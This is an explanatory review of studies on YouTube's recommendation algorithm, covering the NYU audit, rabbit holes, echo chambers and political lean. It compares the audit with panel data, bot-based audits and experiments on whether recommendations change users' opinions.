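The term "rabbit hole" changed meaning between the 2022 working paper and the 2026 article, so the headlines alone can wrongly suggest that the team failed to find rabbit holes in 2022 and then found them in 2026. A person who watches one cooking video and is offered more cooking videos is in a "content rabbit hole" under the 2026 definition, but not in a rabbit hole as the working paper defined it. The 2026 article uses "radicalization pathway" for something close to the older meaning. Its finding on this is about averages, so it does not show whether the larger sample contains a small group like the 14.

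The finding on echo chambers did change. In 2022 the team reported a small gap among people who followed fixed rules, but in 2026 it reported none. Neither the article's abstract nor CSMaP's summary gives a reason. The new grouping may have contributed, since "non-Republicans" includes independents and moderates as well as liberals, which would narrow the gap. The 2022 gap was also clearest at the end of the session, so averaging over all 20 steps would shrink it. Or the original gap may have been partly due to chance, and a larger sample corrected it.

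The contrast between the two conditions also needs a direct test. Suppose the gap between Republicans and others is 0.10 in the preference condition and 0.05 in the audit condition, each with a margin of error of 0.08. Only the first gap would be statistically significant, but the true gaps could still be the same size. CSMaP's summary does not give the size of either gap, so it is hard to judge how firmly the result supports the claim about users' choices.

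### Why the election result can still hold

The 2026 result is compatible with the election study, even though participants in that study also followed fixed rules and got different recommendations depending on their beliefs. Eight extra videos out of 410 would barely change a participant's average score. If all eight scored +1.5 and replaced videos that scored 0, the average would rise by only about 0.03. The real effect would probably be smaller, because some of the extra videos refuted Trump's claims and may have had liberal scores.

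The two analyses also divided people differently. Bisbee and colleagues compared people by how much they worried about fraud, which varies among members of the same party. An algorithm could therefore give Republicans and Democrats similar recommendations on average and still pick out the people most interested in one conspiracy theory, which is why Bisbee and colleagues called for studies of particular issues. Their result also limits what "driven by user behavior" can mean, since YouTube recommended more fraud videos to skeptics even though they made no free choices during the task.

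### Why recommendations moved to the right

In 2022 the team offered two possible explanations for the conservative shift. YouTube's library might be balanced, with the algorithm recommending too many conservative videos, or the library might lean conservative, with the algorithm recommending a representative selection. The researchers said their study could not distinguish between the two. According to *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes*, the 2026 article suggests either that YouTube has more conservative content or that this content has stronger "engagement signals", such as views, watch time and likes. If the engagement signals are stronger, an algorithm with no information about politics could still favor conservative videos because people watch them for longer.

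A skewed library could produce a shift during the session because the researchers had balanced the seed videos across the political spectrum. If YouTube's political videos average +0.25 and participants start at an average of 0, their recommendations will move right as the influence of the seeds fades, as in the invented example above. YouTube's mix of political videos may also have been unusual in the fall of 2020, when Trump's campaign and then his fraud claims dominated the news. If the researchers scored non-political videos too, a growing share of political videos could account for part of the shift.

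Researchers could test the library explanation by scoring a random sample of YouTube videos, like the one the NYU team drew for the election study to estimate how common election videos were. They would have to decide whether a video that nobody watches should count as much as one with a million views. If conservative videos are more popular but no more numerous, the library leans conservative only when each video is weighted by its audience, and earlier recommendations produced part of that audience.

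### What the researchers recommended

In their Brookings article, the researchers argued that no single technical fix was likely to reduce the viewing of harmful videos. They wanted attention paid to the amount of harmful content online and to all the ways people reach it, including links from other sites. They also wrote that users "self-select into viewing the content when offered". The working paper could not show this because its participants had no choice, so in 2022 the claim rested on other teams' research. The preference condition in the 2026 article gave the NYU team some evidence of its own.

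Brown was also cautious about changing the algorithm. She told The Markup that critics of recommendations based on engagement should ask what would replace them. A feed that lists the newest posts first, for example, is easier to understand but also easier to manipulate.

Bisbee and colleagues looked at removing videos as an alternative. In a 10% sample of tweets, they found that the share of election-video links going to videos about fraud fell sharply after YouTube's crackdown began on December 8. They called this evidence only suggestive. December 8 was also the "safe harbor" deadline by which states certified their results, so fading interest in the dispute may explain some of the decline.

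## How the findings compare with other studies (2021 to 2026)

When the NYU team released its working paper in 2022, few researchers had recorded what YouTube recommended to real people. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, found only two recent studies that had used browser plug-ins to do so. Most of the others had followed recommendations from a starting video and ignored personalization. The larger studies published since 2021 cover much of what the NYU audit left out, including what people watch over months and whether recommendations change their opinions.

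### What people watched on their own

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) used a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen to analyze the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 through December 2019. Unlike the NYU audit, this study covers the years that Chaslot, Tufekci and Roose wrote about. The team sorted 974 political channels into six groups from far left to far right, including an "anti-woke" group for channels defined mainly by their opposition to progressive movements.

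Far-right channels had a small audience, but their share of all YouTube watch time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. The share for anti-woke channels more than tripled, from 0.31% to 1.02%.

To see how people reached these videos, the researchers looked at the page each person had open just before. For far-right videos, this was another YouTube video 36% of the time, the YouTube homepage 8% and a page outside YouTube 41%. Even if recommendations caused every view that came from another video or the homepage, they would account for only about 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% of views for mainstream left channels.

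If recommendations drew people toward extremes during a sitting, far-right videos should be more common near the end of long sessions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right videos were spread almost evenly through sessions of at least 20 videos, with slightly more near the beginning. Change could still happen over months. In an average month, 2% of the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right audience, and 6% of the far-right audience moved the other way. But the anti-woke audience became much larger, so 2% of it may have been as many people as 6% of the far-right audience.

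The Nielsen data do not include the recommendations that people saw. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded both the recommendations shown to 1,181 people and their clicks between July and December 2020, a period that includes the NYU audit. Participants used YouTube as they normally would, for a median of 133 days.

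Chen and colleagues counted a click as a "rabbit hole" event only if someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel of a more extreme type than the one they were watching, and did not subscribe to that channel or any other of its type. Only 0.01% of video visits met these conditions, and they came from 3.0% of participants. The 3.0% is close to the 2.7% of people in rabbit holes in the 2022 working paper, but one click in several months was enough for Chen's definition, while the NYU definition depended on how a whole session of recommendations developed.

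The conditions about subscriptions also exclude people who had subscribed to such channels after discovering them through the algorithm years earlier. For this and other reasons, the researchers treat their figure as a lower bound. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The heaviest viewers tended to have expressed hostility toward women in a 2018 survey.

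The study also supports the "content rabbit hole" described in the 2026 NYU article. When people watched a video from an alternative channel, 48% of the recommendations were for other alternative videos. For extremist channels, the figure was 41%. People watching mainstream news or non-political videos rarely saw recommendations for either kind.

### Does YouTube lean left or right?

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers that imitate users. Each one watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one political position on a scale from very left to very right. It then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps. The researchers could therefore show how YouTube responds to a known viewing history,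 whereas the NYU team could not control what its participants had watched.

The researchers scored a video by looking at who had shared it on Twitter:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R and L are the numbers of prominent right-wing and left-wing accounts that a video's sharers followed. If they followed 30 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, the video would score +0.5.

When Haroon and colleagues trained sock puppets on centrist videos, the top homepage recommendation was centrist 30% of the time and right or very right 44% of the time. A smaller group trained on equal amounts of very left and very right content also got mostly right-leaning recommendations. The researchers inferred that the algorithm has a right-wing bias, which fits the shift to the right in the NYU audit.

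Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, came to the opposite conclusion using 360 bots, each with its own new Google account. Before the bots had watched anything, 3% of the videos on their homepages were about news and politics. Of these, 51% came from the center, 42% from the left and 6% from the right. Each bot then watched 30 videos from one political category and 30 from another. The researchers counted how many videos from the second category a bot had to watch before recommendations from that category permanently outnumbered those from the first. Going from far left to far right took 29 videos on average, while the reverse took two.

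| | NYU audit | Haroon and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Real users' own | Bots, not signed in | Bots with new accounts |
| Period | Fall 2020 | Before August 2022 | December 2022 to January 2023 |
| Recommendations | Beside the video | Homepage and "up next" | Homepage, on phones |
| Basis of the political scale | Reddit votes | Twitter follows | Labels for whole channels |
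| Reported lean | Right | Right | Left |

The choice of scale alone could produce opposite results. Ibrahim and colleagues count late-night talk shows as left, and they put Joe Rogan's podcast in a separate anti-woke class that is neither left nor right. By their count, a page with four late-night clips, two mainstream news reports, three anti-woke podcasts and one Fox News segment would be 40% left and 10% right. If a scale like NYU's gave the clips −0.3 each, the news reports 0, the podcasts +0.6 and the Fox segment +1.0, the same page would average +0.16, or slightly conservative.

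This can't explain what the new accounts saw, because almost none of those videos were anti-woke. The starting point matters more there, since a new account gets YouTube's default recommendations, while the NYU participants had years of history and mostly started on a political video. The default result also rests on few videos. The researchers had baseline data for 272 bots with 20 recommendations each, and 3% of those recommendations is only about 160.

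The timing of the studies may also matter, since the NYU audit took place around a presidential election. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated their test of the two extremes six months later and again found that recommendations pulled away from the far right more strongly than from the far left, so one month's news is unlikely to explain their result.

The studies also measured different outcomes. The NYU team measured the average slant of recommendations as people clicked from page to page, while Ibrahim and colleagues measured how quickly one class of video replaced another. If YouTube recommends borderline content less often, and more of that content is on the far right, a bot would leave the far right quickly even if the algorithm had no preference for the left. Ibrahim's team tried to rule out a related explanation by comparing videos with 17,689 headlines that fact-checkers had rated false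 or unproven. Only about 0.05% of the videos were similar, and the share was small in every class. But a video can come close to breaking YouTube's rules on hate speech without repeating any of those headlines. Borderline content is a weaker explanation for the results on the ordinary right. Bots going from the right to the left got there after a single video, while those going from the left to the right did not get there within 30.

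None of these studies establishes a lean that holds for all users, periods and ways of scoring videos. They also don't settle whether a lean comes from the algorithm or from what is popular. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) offers a way to test this. It found a Republican skew in TikTok's recommendations. The researchers then compared what their bots saw with an estimate of what the feeds would contain if they depended only on measures such as views, likes and comments. A similar calculation with the NYU data could test whether engagement explains the shift to the right.

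### Why audits and viewing data seem to disagree

Extreme recommendations look easy to find in audits. In Haroon and colleagues' study, channels that earlier researchers had labeled conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic made up at most 2.5% of recommendations at any step, yet 36.1% of the sock puppets encountered at least one such recommendation. The labels were broad, including "socialist" and "Intellectual Dark Web". These recommendations were also unevenly distributed. The sock puppets got about 90,000 of them in total, an average of 0.9 each. If they had been spread at random, about 59% of the sock puppets would have encountered at least one, rather than 36.1%.

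The very right videos that very right sock puppets watched became only slightly more extreme, with their average score rising from +0.77 to +0.79. This average includes only videos in the very right category, which starts at +0.6, so it could not change much. The share of videos in that category is more informative, and it rose by 37% in relative terms from the start to the end of the trail. For very left sock puppets, the share of very left videos was roughly stable.

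In 2023, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West called the apparent conflict between audits and viewing data the "amplification paradox". Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) summarize their explanation in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*. Simulated users who blindly followed recommendations saw more and more niche content, but those who chose what they liked saw less of it.

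An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 1% of recommendations are extreme when someone is watching an ordinary video, and 45% when they are watching an extreme one. Three people use this system for a long time. The first clicks at random, the second is a tenth as likely to click an extreme recommendation as an ordinary one, and the third is ten times as likely.

| Viewer | Chance that the next video is extreme, after an ordinary one | After an extreme one | Long-run share of extreme videos |
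|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids extreme videos | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Clicks at random | 1% | 45% | 1.8% |
| Seeks extreme videos | 9.2% | 89% | 46% |

An audit with random clicks would show that the system nearly doubles exposure, from 1% to 1.8%. A panel in which almost everyone avoids extreme videos would show very little extreme viewing, most of it by a few people, much as Chen and colleagues found. Both results would be correct. The enthusiast would watch far fewer extreme videos if YouTube did not recommend more of them after each one.

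Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to measure the algorithm's effect more directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). They argued that audits such as NYU's lack a comparison with what people would have watched by following their own preferences. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right news, and had four bots watch the first 60 videos of each history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the others followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation beside the video.

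For each person, the researchers calculated:

preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the viewing history. According to the published regression, someone whose first 60 videos included 20 far-right ones and no other political ones would then watch videos about 0.09 more partisan than those watched by a bot that played the top recommendation. That gap is a little more than one standard deviation of the video scores. So on average, following the recommendations made viewing more moderate.

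This result shows that blindly following the 2023 algorithm would have led heavy far-right viewers to less partisan videos than the ones they actually watched. It does not show what people would watch on a YouTube without recommendations, because the real users had found some of their videos through recommendations, and earlier recommendations may have helped shape their tastes.

In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations beside the video nearly disappeared within about 30 moderate videos, whether the bots had first watched 30 or 120 far-right ones. A few remained on the homepage even after 90 moderate videos. Because the NYU audit left out the homepage, it may have missed some of the lasting effect of users' viewing history on their recommendations.

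### How the method affects the result

Chandio and colleagues tested how much an auditor's choices affect the results. They trained bots on either popular or obscure videos, started them on either a popular or an obscure video, and compared the recommendations. Changing the starting video generally had a larger effect than changing all 32 training videos. Two teams could therefore give their bots the same history and reach different conclusions because they started from different videos. The NYU team reduced this risk by choosing its starting videos at random.

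Recommendations also changed with the number of steps. Videos recommended on the first page averaged 13.7 million views, compared with 6.0 million on the tenth, and came from a wider variety of channels. This resembles the narrowing in the NYU audit. A study that stops after one page may therefore make YouTube's recommendations look more mainstream than one that continues for 20.

Some other choices made no detectable difference. Bots that watched 10% of each video got similar recommendations to bots that watched more, which somewhat eases the concern about NYU participants who clicked quickly. But 10% of a long video can be several minutes, and many participants stayed only seconds. Chandio and colleagues also found no significant difference between bots with accounts and bots that YouTube could recognize only by their cookies. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues saw differences in their own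 tests and used accounts for every bot. Chandio's comparison used only four sets of recommendations of each kind, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Do recommendations change opinions?

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a website that looked like YouTube. One was about gun control and three were about the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched an assigned video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. The lists were either balanced, with two videos on each side of the issue, or slanted, with three videos that agreed with the one just watched and one that did not.

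The slanted lists changed what people watched. Compared with balanced lists, they raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the experiments were large enough to detect average shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started on a conservative video moved 0.05. That experiment had the most usable participants, so the others may have missed small effects.

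The slanted lists were also milder than they sound, because each list favored the side of the last video. Someone choosing at random would have a 75% chance of picking a video on the starting side at first. That chance would fall to 63%, 56% and 53% on later choices, because after a switch the next list would favor the other side. The average is 62%, only 12 points higher than with a balanced list.

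The fourth experiment removed this problem by giving people a fixed sequence of videos. Sequences that became more extreme had no measurably greater effect on opinions than sequences that did not. The videos could still persuade people, since moderates' opinions depended on whether the videos were liberal or conservative.

Participants in the first three experiments watched for 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, vulnerable group. For ethical reasons, they also avoided the subjects that worry people most, such as white nationalism.

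### What individual cases can show

No experiment of this kind could reproduce the time that Caleb Cain spent on YouTube. In their 2021 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues argued that on a site with almost two billion users one can find an example of nearly anything, so vivid stories are not evidence of a systematic problem. They are right that such stories don't show how common a problem is, but studies of ordinary users can easily miss something rare. If recommendations had radicalized one user in 10,000, that would be 25,000 of the roughly 250 million Americans who use YouTube, but a random sample of 1,181 users would have an 89% chance of including none of them.

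Individual cases can show that a path exists and what made someone stay or leave, but they are much weaker evidence about causes. Someone who blames autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, may correctly remember that it played a certain video but not know whether they would have found that video anyway. People who have left an extremist movement may also prefer an explanation that makes them less responsible.

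A viewing history like Cain's allows a better test than memory alone. Researchers could train counterfactual bots on the first part of the history, then compare the videos the bots reach by following recommendations with the ones he watched next. But they could run the bots only on today's algorithm, because nobody outside YouTube can recreate the one Cain used.
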